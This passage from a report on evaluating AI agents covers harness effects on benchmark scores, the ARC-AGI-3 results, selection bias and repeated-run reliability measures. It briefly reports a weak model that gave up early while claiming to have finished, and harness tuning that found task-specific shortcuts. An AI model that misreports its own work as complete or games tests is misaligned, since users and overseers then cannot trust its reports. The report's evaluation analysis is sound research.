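| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, was 18.5 squared points, and the variance across models, averaged over the harnesses, was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. Both variances include the interaction between harness and model. When the interaction is counted separately, the variance is 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for the interaction.

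Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. Their ratio of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and harnesses they tested, and they don't claim it holds elsewhere. They chose models with nearly equal coding scores on a public leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4, so the differences between models were likely to be small. They also included a deliberately bare harness, which made the differences between harnesses large. Without it, the ratio falls to about 3.3. Adding a fourth model that scored ten points below the average of the other three in every harness would bring the ratio down to about 0.9.

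Most of the gaps between models in the grid could also be chance. Each score has a standard error of roughly four points as an estimate of performance on other coding tasks. Much of that error cancels out when scores are compared, because every cell uses the same tasks, but the variation between runs does not. Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run standard deviations above 1.5 points on the full set of 500 tasks. On 100 tasks, that would be more than 3 points for one run and more than 2 for the average of two.

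Zhang and colleagues' repeat runs look much steadier, since the two runs in a cell never differ by more than one point. With the noise Bjarnason and colleagues measured, nine pairs this close would be very unlikely. The setup may be unusually stable, or the paired runs may not be fully independent. A repeat by another team would help settle this.

The gain from better harnesses is hard to explain as noise. All three models improved at both steps, and their average rose from 53% to 63%. The ranking reversals are much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses, and the order of the models changed in six of the nine comparisons. In every reversal, the two models were within 2.5 points of each other under at least one of the two harnesses. If GPT-5.4 had succeeded two more times in its 200 attempts under the improved harness, it would have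 beaten Kimi K2.6 under every harness, and two of the reversals would disappear. Six is the most reversals possible with three models and three harnesses. If the models were equally good and only chance decided their order under each harness, all six would still appear about 47% of the time.

### Comparisons with large gaps

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers a wider range of tasks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. Before this, researchers had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks have only one harness, so the project isn't a full factorial design. It compares specialised harnesses, each built for one benchmark, with a general one on only two benchmarks. The team dropped a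 third benchmark from this comparison after discovering that the specialised harness's prompt contained tasks from the test.

The specialised harness scored higher than the general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues cite leaderboard scores in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets 68% on the SWE-bench tasks with the specialised harness and 34% with the general one, while GPT-5 gets 46% and 12%. A model can therefore lose much of its score in an unsuitable harness, but these comparisons don't identify the cause, because the harnesses differ in their prompts, tools and control of the run all at once.

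Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and analysis plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first harness was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a plan and then carry it out.

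The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 56% with the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the provider's software. Counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. The right figure is uncertain, since the fault affected the more elaborate harnesses most and the crashed attempts may not be typical. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results didn't support this.

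The harnesses also had different tools. The plain loop had a web browser, and the other two had a search tool and a text editor instead. In Starace's regression, the two harnesses with identical tools helped Opus by almost the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points. They can't explain every difference between harnesses, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75% of the harder questions in one of those two harnesses and 86% in the other.

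Li, Zhou and colleagues report one of the clearest interactions between model and harness, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead could be chance, but GPT's 19-task lead is statistically significant regardless of how many tasks both models solved. The study counts only one run per task and doesn't match all the settings, so its results can't isolate the effect of any one component. Even so, Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in PI than in OpenHands and GPT solved seven more, so a reader who saw results from only one harness would underestimate one of the models.

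### Comparisons with small gaps

Other comparisons found that the harness hardly affected success. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a cleaned-up set of long software problems. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi (which Li, Zhou and colleagues write as PI) and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

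The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3, and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three, which did worst in Pi. With this many tasks, the standard error of each score is about one point, so it is fairly well established that the gaps for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are small. But both of those models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to help.

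*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks, using three open-source harnesses. The models solved between 38% and 50% of tasks, which left more room for the harness to raise or lower the score. For the same model, success rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the largest difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a large effect.

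Their other result is much clearer. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models, and the intervals are far apart. The two harnesses count tokens somewhat differently. OpenCode also has no turn limit, but most of its runs stayed below the others' limit, so unusually long runs aren't the main reason for the gap. The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped when stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time.

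*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested agents on 36 AI research and engineering tasks, such as improving a model or speeding up a program, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. It ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code three times per task in each of Claude Code, the model developer's own harness and OpenCode. On a scale from 0 to 1, each model's best-of-three score varied by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the models ranked in the same order in every harness. Average scores varied somewhat more. Kimi's was 0.055 higher in its developer's harness than in Claude Code, mainly because its runs were more consistent there.

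METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, also reports little effect from switching to commercial harnesses. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same models in METR's own harness. It measures each agent's time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which the agent's success rate falls to a set level. METR adds that its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and that small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, might have helped moderately.

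### Why the results differ

The table applies the three-way split to the published scores, which makes some of these studies easier to compare. It leaves out variation between tasks, and chance inflates all three parts somewhat.

| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, three models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, five models on Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
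| The same, Claude and GPT only | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The choice of models explains much of the disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved no more than 6 of the 63 tasks in any harness, so the model accounts for most of the variance. With only the two strongest models, the interaction between model and harness accounts for the largest share. A harness can therefore reverse the order of two closely matched models but have little effect on a ranking of models that range from weak to strong. Li, Yang and colleagues' rankings may have held partly because their models were further apart in ability than those of Zhang and colleagues.

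The harnesses matter just as much. Large gaps tend to appear when one harness lacks something the task needs or was built for other work. Zhang and colleagues' minimal harness could not retry a failed tool call, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared a general harness with specialised ones. Both Dan and colleagues and Li, Yang and colleagues compared harnesses that people already use for this kind of work, and most of the gaps they found were small. But Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower with PI than with OpenHands, both established harnesses. A harness that works well with one model may work poorly with another.

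Wang and Huang's results suggest that very weak models need the most help. They compared their harness with three others on 18 tasks, using models of four sizes. Theirs averaged 0.89 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.63, 0.48 and 0.41. They designed both the harness and the tasks, which may have favoured their harness, but the smallest model's failures are still informative. In the other harnesses, 53 of its 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. It usually gave up or claimed to have finished long before it had tried everything.

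Among stronger models, the pattern is much less regular. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between harnesses shrank from the weakest Claude model to the strongest once Starace left out the crashed attempts, but on the harder questions it stayed large for all three. In *PolyWorkBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored between 0.78 and 0.79 in all four. Each figure comes from the best of up to three runs, so chance may have raised some of them. Still, the stronger model depended far more on the harness, which a tester could not have predicted from its overall ability.

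Long tasks give a harness more chances to lose information or catch a mistake, which is why Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to long tasks. Starace's results fit this explanation, since the gaps for Opus were larger on the harder questions. Li, Yang and colleagues' results fit it less well, because their tasks last for hours and the harness barely changed the best scores. However, their agents could repeatedly test and improve their work, so an agent that made an early mistake had time to fix it. Task length may matter less than whether the agent can recover when something goes wrong.

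Much of the disagreement over harness effects disappears when researchers look at cost as well as success. A study that reports only success rates can find almost no effect from a harness that greatly increases cost. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 had nearly the same success rate in Pi and mini-swe-agent, but used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 each and 52% in another harness, DSH, at $19.94 each. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, however, the general harness cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons but usually solved fewer tasks.

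### Should anyone try to separate them?

Every deployed model runs in some kind of harness. A customer who buys a coding agent gets the model and harness together, and may not care how much each contributes to the agent's performance. On this view, testers should run the product as its developer ships it and leave specialists to measure the separate contributions. Testing every model in one shared harness could even mislead the buyer, because it measures a combination of model and harness that nobody sells.

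Zhang and colleagues accept this as a description of deployment. But they reply that many readers use the scores to rank models, and a score for a whole product can't support that ranking because it describes one model in one version of one harness, with particular tools, limits and hardware. To compare models, testers need either a locked harness, which is the same for every model, or a factorial design. They should also disclose what the harness does. A locked harness still gives a ranking only for that harness. Epoch AI points out that measuring the best that current systems can do instead requires products such as Claude Code, whose results are harder to reproduce.

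Testing a model only in its developer's own harness doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of their three benchmarks, but scored 8 points higher in OpenHands on the third. GPT never scored highest in Codex, OpenAI's harness.

If the shop buys a complete refund agent, a test of that agent is the relevant one, and the shop doesn't need to know how much the harness contributed. If it instead puts the same model into its own harness, it needs a new test.

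## How do testers' choices raise or lower measured capability?

If the shop builds and tests its own refund agent, it has to decide how long the model may think, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use, and what happens to the start of a long conversation. These decisions don't change the model, but they can move its score from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, as happened in 2026 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

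### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple turn-based games played on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. It scores an AI system on how few actions it needs to finish each level, compared with people who are also playing for the first time.

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a scoring formula that squares the ratio of the human baseline's actions to the system's, so a system that needs ten times as many actions gets 1% for a level. Later levels count for more. The foundation has published 25 of the games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

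At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and all the leading models scored below 1%. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games. The record of past grids soon fills a model's context, so a team from Duke University built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search that record. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

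Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the harness's three target games, and the researchers had no access to the full public set at the time, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game and not to another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead describes the two results as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and ARC Prize took them as evidence that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones. An agent from the same Duke team averages 50.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, and that average is a better guide to the team's approach than either single result.

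In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, and the company investigated why the score was so low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to ARC Prize's harness. The model writes private reasoning before each move, and the harness discarded it afterward. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest messages.

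OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises older messages instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The 38.3% can't be compared directly with the official 7.8%, because they come from different games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 38.3% alongside the 7.8% and the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. These scores aren't enough to tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 was better.

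By September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and prompts it to write notes to itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

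| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results from each column, but one was measured at maximum effort and the other at high effort. At equal effort, the harnesses' scores differed by at least 35 points.

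Many news outlets instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW did the same and points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

By late November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% came from the Provider Adapter harness. The rise from below 1% in eight months therefore reflects both better models and a different harness. ARC Prize also changed the basic test by rewording its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, as it disclosed in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

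### How forgetting lowers a score

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested when an agent's performance suffers because the harness drops old turns. In a synthetic task, the agent sees a fact early and needs it many steps later to choose among ten options. With the full history, a small OpenAI model chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the oldest turns, the model chose correctly in only 15 of 200, about what guessing would get. When the agent could look the fact up again, it did so and got all 200 right, even with the shortened history. A small Claude model showed the same contrast.

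Dropping old turns from the context does little harm to a refund agent that can query the order records again, but much more harm in a game with unstated rules, where the agent mostly needs what it has worked out for itself.

Lencevicius then ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public ARC-AGI-3 games, changing the harness step by step from Standard to Provider Adapter.

| What the harness does | Average score |
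|---|---|
| Drops old turns, invites notes (Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Summarises old turns, keeps reasoning, no invitation (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

Replacing deletion with summaries closed 54 points of the 63-point gap between the two harnesses, without keeping any of the model's private reasoning. This suggests that a harness may not need a developer's special features to close most of the gap.

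The gain from retaining the reasoning is very uncertain. Lencevicius counted one run per game in each setup, but two runs of the Standard setup on the same game scored 58 and 18. In another setup, one run ended in an error after scoring 71, and its replacement scored 18. Retaining the reasoning accounts for 35% or 57% of the gap, depending on which of those two runs is counted. Lencevicius also chose games with a large published gap, so the average benefit across all the games is probably smaller.

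### Removing an obstacle or building in the answer

ARC Prize also released a harness that replays recorded human moves. It scores 100% on the public games but would be useless on any others. OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games and could help with any long conversation. The replay harness and the settings both raise the public score a great deal, so readers can't tell from the score alone whether a harness removed an obstacle or supplied the answers.

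Many harnesses fall between these extremes. ARC Prize distinguishes task-specific overfitting, where the builder knew the test games, from domain-specific overfitting, where the harness contains strategies for this type of game in general. A hint such as "try every button once before planning" gives away no solutions, but it reduces the exploring the model has to do, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

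In response to OpenAI's July result, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, The Decoder reports. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates a "potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

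Chollet's rule is based on where a feature came from, which is easier to check than whether it helps elsewhere. But a feature's origin doesn't always show whether it will be useful for other tasks. The Duke team developed its harness for these games, yet the harness, with its searchable history, might help with many long tasks. If a harness will be used for other work, testing it on that work is more informative than asking why somebody built it.

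ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets rules for some of these choices. ARC Prize labels each score with its harness and leaves tools such as code execution off unless it declares them. Each score comes from a single run. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but every Astra run in the table cost more.

Relying on a single run is less of a problem here because each score averages 55 games. If every game varied between runs as much as the one that scored 58 and 18, the overall score would have a run-to-run standard deviation of about 4 points. That is far too small to explain the gap between the harnesses, but Astra's 3-point gain from extra-high to maximum effort may be noise.

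When an outside team submits a system, ARC Prize also requires its public and semi-private results to be within 15 points of each other before accepting a new score. The harness that replays human moves would fail because it would score 100% on the public games and close to zero on the semi-private ones. Milder overfitting could pass. The policy describes the public games as harder, so a system that hasn't overfitted might score 60% on them and 70% on the semi-private games. If overfitting added 20 points to its public score, the results would be 80% and 70%, and ARC Prize would accept them. The technical report from March, however, called the public games materially easier, so outsiders can't be sure which set a system should score higher on without overfitting.

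### Effort, budgets and tools

More reasoning effort usually raises a score, but how much depends on the rest of the setup. In the Standard harness, Astra's score varied by 45 points across the effort settings. In the Provider Adapter harness, it varied by about 3 points, partly because every score was already close to 100%. Astra even scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort.

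In the Standard harness, low effort cost $12,000 more than maximum effort and scored 45 points lower. One likely reason is that a model wastes fewer moves at higher effort, and every move requires sending the conversation again.

Testing a model at several budgets shows whether the budget is limiting its score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. Output rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, while the score on the company's index of many benchmarks rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from extra-high to maximum effort, added one point and cost $1.04 more per task, so more effort of this kind would probably add little on those tasks. By contrast, Astra's scores in the Standard harness were still rising at the top setting, so 62.7% may not be the most it could achieve there.

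Practical constraints often limit which effort settings a tester tries. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the organization tested Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort setting because it had little time. Developers can also report scores from settings that customers can't use. TNW reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on a security benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for that model.

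Limits on the number of actions can also lower scores, and they are less visible than limits on effort. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But an agent stopped on one level never reaches the later ones, which are worth more. For example, an agent might need six times the human number of actions to finish the first level of a five-level game, but be able to match the human baseline on the other four. The limit would reduce its score from 94% to zero.

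This example is extreme, but the pattern is realistic. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. One would therefore expect such a model to start slowly and then play efficiently.

Tools can matter as much as thinking time. ARC Prize put Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5% on the semi-private games in its own harness. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got 44.3% from the same model on the public games using Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding harness. The games and much else differed besides the tools, so the 43-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any one factor. It does show that 1.5% would be a very misleading description of what the model could do with widely available software.

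Wang and colleagues also let the agent rewrite its own notes, instructions and tools while it played. They started from a harness built for visual games, and the agent's changes raised Opus 4.8's average from 43.3% to 77.5%. The agent wrote small programs, including one that compares successive grids to find what changed. GPT-6 Astra similarly built solvers for individual games when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of model and tools. It also warns against comparing them with the human scores, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or notepad.

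People can help an agent before a run as well as during it. Someone who studies the agent's failures and adds a tool to prevent them has done part of the work, even if nobody intervenes afterwards. This help is legitimate if the deployed agent has the same tool and the tool still works on new tasks. Help during a run, such as getting the agent past a login page, matters most in long projects.

### Several attempts, one answer

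A tester can also give the agent several attempts at each task and count only the best one, a method called best-of-n. How much this raises the score depends on who or what chooses the best attempt.

Wang and colleagues measured how selecting among repeated attempts changes scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They ran three models, with five attempts per task. A single attempt succeeded about 68% of the time. The average score rose to 72.3% when each model chose the best of its own five attempts, and to 82.0% when a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. The last two scores differ because the models often failed to recognise a correct solution among their own attempts.

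The 82.0% figure is realistic for a programmer who has good tests and can discard attempts that fail them. Most users have no such tests, so their results would be closer to 72.3%. The shop can use best-of-n for refunds only if it keeps the payment tool switched off until it has chosen an attempt. Otherwise, five attempts might pay the customer five times.

Extra attempts can also make a harness look better than it is. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues showed that retrying a programming problem could match much more elaborate agents at a lower cost. Wang and colleagues found that newer studies of automatic harness tuning, in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrites another's harness, had not compared the method with spending the same budget on more attempts. When they made that comparison with the tests available, the tuned harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt,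 while the original harness scored 82.0% with best-of-five.

### The best of ten equal agents

Suppose the shop's engineer writes ten versions of the agent's prompt, each of which would succeed on half of all refund requests. The engineer tests every version on 50 requests and reports the highest score.

Each score has a standard error of 7.1 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected best score is

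50 + 1.54 × 7.1 ≈ 61%

The engineer measured each version honestly, but the reported score is on average 11 points too high. At least one of the ten versions will score 60% or more about two times in three. This selection bias grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of tasks.

| Versions tried, all with a true rate of 50% | Expected best score on 50 tasks | Expected best score on 500 tasks |
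|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 5 | 58% | 53% |
| 10 | 61% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 56% |

The table assumes independent errors. If all ten versions face the same 50 requests, an easy batch raises every score together without favoring any version. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected best of ten is about 58%. If the versions really differ, choosing the highest scorer is still sensible because it is more likely than the others to be good, but its score will tend to be too high.

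The usual margin of error doesn't account for the luck that comes with selecting the highest score. A reader who sees only "61% on 50 tasks" would calculate an interval from about 47% to 75%, centred on a score that this luck has already inflated.

Testers can create the same bias without setting out to compare versions. Rerunning a crashed test, fixing a grader or dropping a few tasks that seem unfair can each be justified, but doing so only when the score is low introduces the bias. TNW reports that five figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed after publication, including a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that models, harnesses and grading are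 often still changing in the last hours before a launch. Chen wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score.

Picking the best of ten setups biases the score even when an engineer does it in good faith, because the result is the same 61%. Readers need to know how many setups the testers tried, as well as which one they reported.

### Testing the choice on new tasks

To remove the bias, the engineer has to pick the winner using the first 50 requests, then freeze its prompt, tools, limits and model version. The engineer then runs it on 50 held-out requests, which nobody used while building or tuning the agent. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over to these requests, so its expected score is 50%, the true rate. The score still has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

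This works only once. If the engineer dislikes the result, changes the prompt and reruns the same 50 requests, those requests have become part of the tuning.

Wang and colleagues tested whether automatic harness tuning improves results on new tasks. They split Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final 34 tasks, the average score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. One model gained 1.2 points, one lost 1.4 and one stayed the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the tuning mostly found shortcuts for particular tasks.

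That reading is reasonable, but this test is too small to rule out a useful gain. With 34 tasks and two runs of each, a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Ten tasks are also too few to choose a harness reliably, because a score on them has a standard error of around 15 points. The tuning may have produced a better harness that the selection step missed. The result does show that a gain on the tuning tasks may not appear on others.

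*AI Agents That Matter* had described the general problem two years earlier. Many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets, and some had none, so developers could tune an agent on the same tasks that produced its published score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also argued that what testers need to hold out depends on how general the agent is meant to be. The shop can test a refund agent for its own customers on new requests from those customers. To show that the agent works for any retailer, the shop would have to hold out entire retailers, with different policies and tools.

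The same group later dropped τ-bench from its harness comparison because a prompt contained test tasks, included as worked examples to show the model good service. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for help, and the agent has to follow company policy. Developers can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the prompt with the test tasks before they run anything.

Held-out tasks can also show that a purpose-built system generalises. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and ARC Prize runs that competition on its fully private games. ARC Prize would still call such a system specialised, because its developers prepared it for games of this type. But the system can't have earned its score by memorising solutions to the public games, and the result is evidence that specially engineered harnesses can work on games their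 builders haven't seen.

Even private tasks may be less new to a model than they appear. ARC Prize found a hint of this in an earlier benchmark, which represents colours as numbers. The test prompt did not include the key matching numbers to colours, but Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning. ARC Prize infers that the model was trained on a lot of similar data. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, a developer can prepare a model for them by training it on huge numbers of generated lookalikes, without seeing a private task. ARC Prize therefore made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones.

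### How hard should testers try?

Risk assessors need the upper bound of a model's capability, and an official score can fall far below it. In July, ARC Prize officially scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, using one harness at one effort setting. NVIDIA later announced that its own agent system had raised the same model's score from that 30% baseline to 100%. Outside teams normally have access only to the public games, so the two scores may come from different sets of games, but that is unlikely to explain most of the 70-point difference. An assessor who treated the July score as a limit would have greatly underestimated a model that was already on sale.

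Strong elicitation does not always require experts. OpenAI's two settings, documented features that any customer could turn on, nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. A criminal using the normal product with both turned on would have had a more capable agent than the one in the official test.

The highest score a system can reach still doesn't predict how it will perform in ordinary use, partly because many users wouldn't pay what that score costs. Astra's 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize's human testers cost roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also objects that a high score from a heavily engineered system partly measures the intelligence of its engineers.

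A risk assessor often needs to know only whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. If it succeeds with one of ten harnesses and checking confirms the success, the failures with the other nine don't change that finding, so selection bias doesn't undermine it. Selection bias does affect estimates of how often the best harness would succeed, so the assessor needs to measure that rate on new tasks.

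Testers should also match their level of effort to the people the assessor is worried about. A result that took a large research team to produce is weak evidence of what a lone fraudster can do this month, although the fraudster may be able to download the finished harness next month. Any estimate of what ordinary users can do today should include methods that need only a documented setting.

Before testers treat a failure as evidence that a model can't do a task, they should at least keep the model's reasoning, raise the budget until the score stops improving, and check the failed runs for obstacles.

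## If a system can do a task, how often will it?

The refund agent has refunded one customer for a cracked kettle, so it can do the task. Suppose five customers write in with the same complaint. The shop wants to know how likely all five are to get their money back.

Two measures describe repeated attempts at one task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

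pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a system has a 90% chance of completing a task on each independent run, at least one of five runs will succeed 99.999% of the time, but all five will succeed only 59% of the time. The gap widens with more runs, and the chance that all twenty of twenty runs succeed is 12%.

If a programmer can test five attempts and keep one that works, the useful measure is pass@5, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For five customers who each request a refund, it is pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, because each customer needs their own refund.

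### The same average from different agents

When a test has many tasks, the tester calculates each measure for every task and averages the values. The result depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. All three agents in this table succeed in 60% of their runs.

| How the successes are spread | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 60% | 60% |
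| Half of tasks succeed 90% of the time, half 30% | 92% | 30% |
| Every task succeeds 60% of the time | 99% | 7.8% |

The shop could use the agent in the top row by finding out which requests it always fails and sending those to staff. That won't work with the agent in the bottom row, because it may fail on any request.

pass^5 doesn't give the chance that the next five customers, each with a different problem, all get the right result. If their requests are a random draw, that chance is 0.6^5, or 7.8%, for all three agents. pass^k only measures how consistent an agent is when the same task comes up again.

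These agents can't be distinguished by running each task only once. The earlier calculations showed that repeating the same tasks adds little precision to an estimate of the average, but repetition is the only way to see how the successes are spread.

Real agents tend to fall between the extremes. In *KISS Sorcar*, Sen (2026) tested a free coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five runs of each. The assistant passed 62.2% of its runs. It solved 78.7% of the tasks at least once and 43.8% every time. If its chance of passing had been 62.2% on every task, it would have solved about 99% of them at least once and about 9% every time.

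The assistant solved 39 tasks in all five runs, never solved 19, and had mixed results on the other 31, where it passed about half its runs. It would probably fail some of the 39 if given more runs, since an assistant with an 80% chance of solving a task will still solve it five times out of five about a third of the time.

Scores that give credit for corrected work can hide inconsistency too. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents build the same web application 90 times and checked 14 features each time. A feature earned three points if it worked at once and two if it worked after a single correction. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 41.3 points out of 42, but at one reasoning-effort setting only 5 of 18 runs needed no correction, compared with 16 of 18 at the next setting up.

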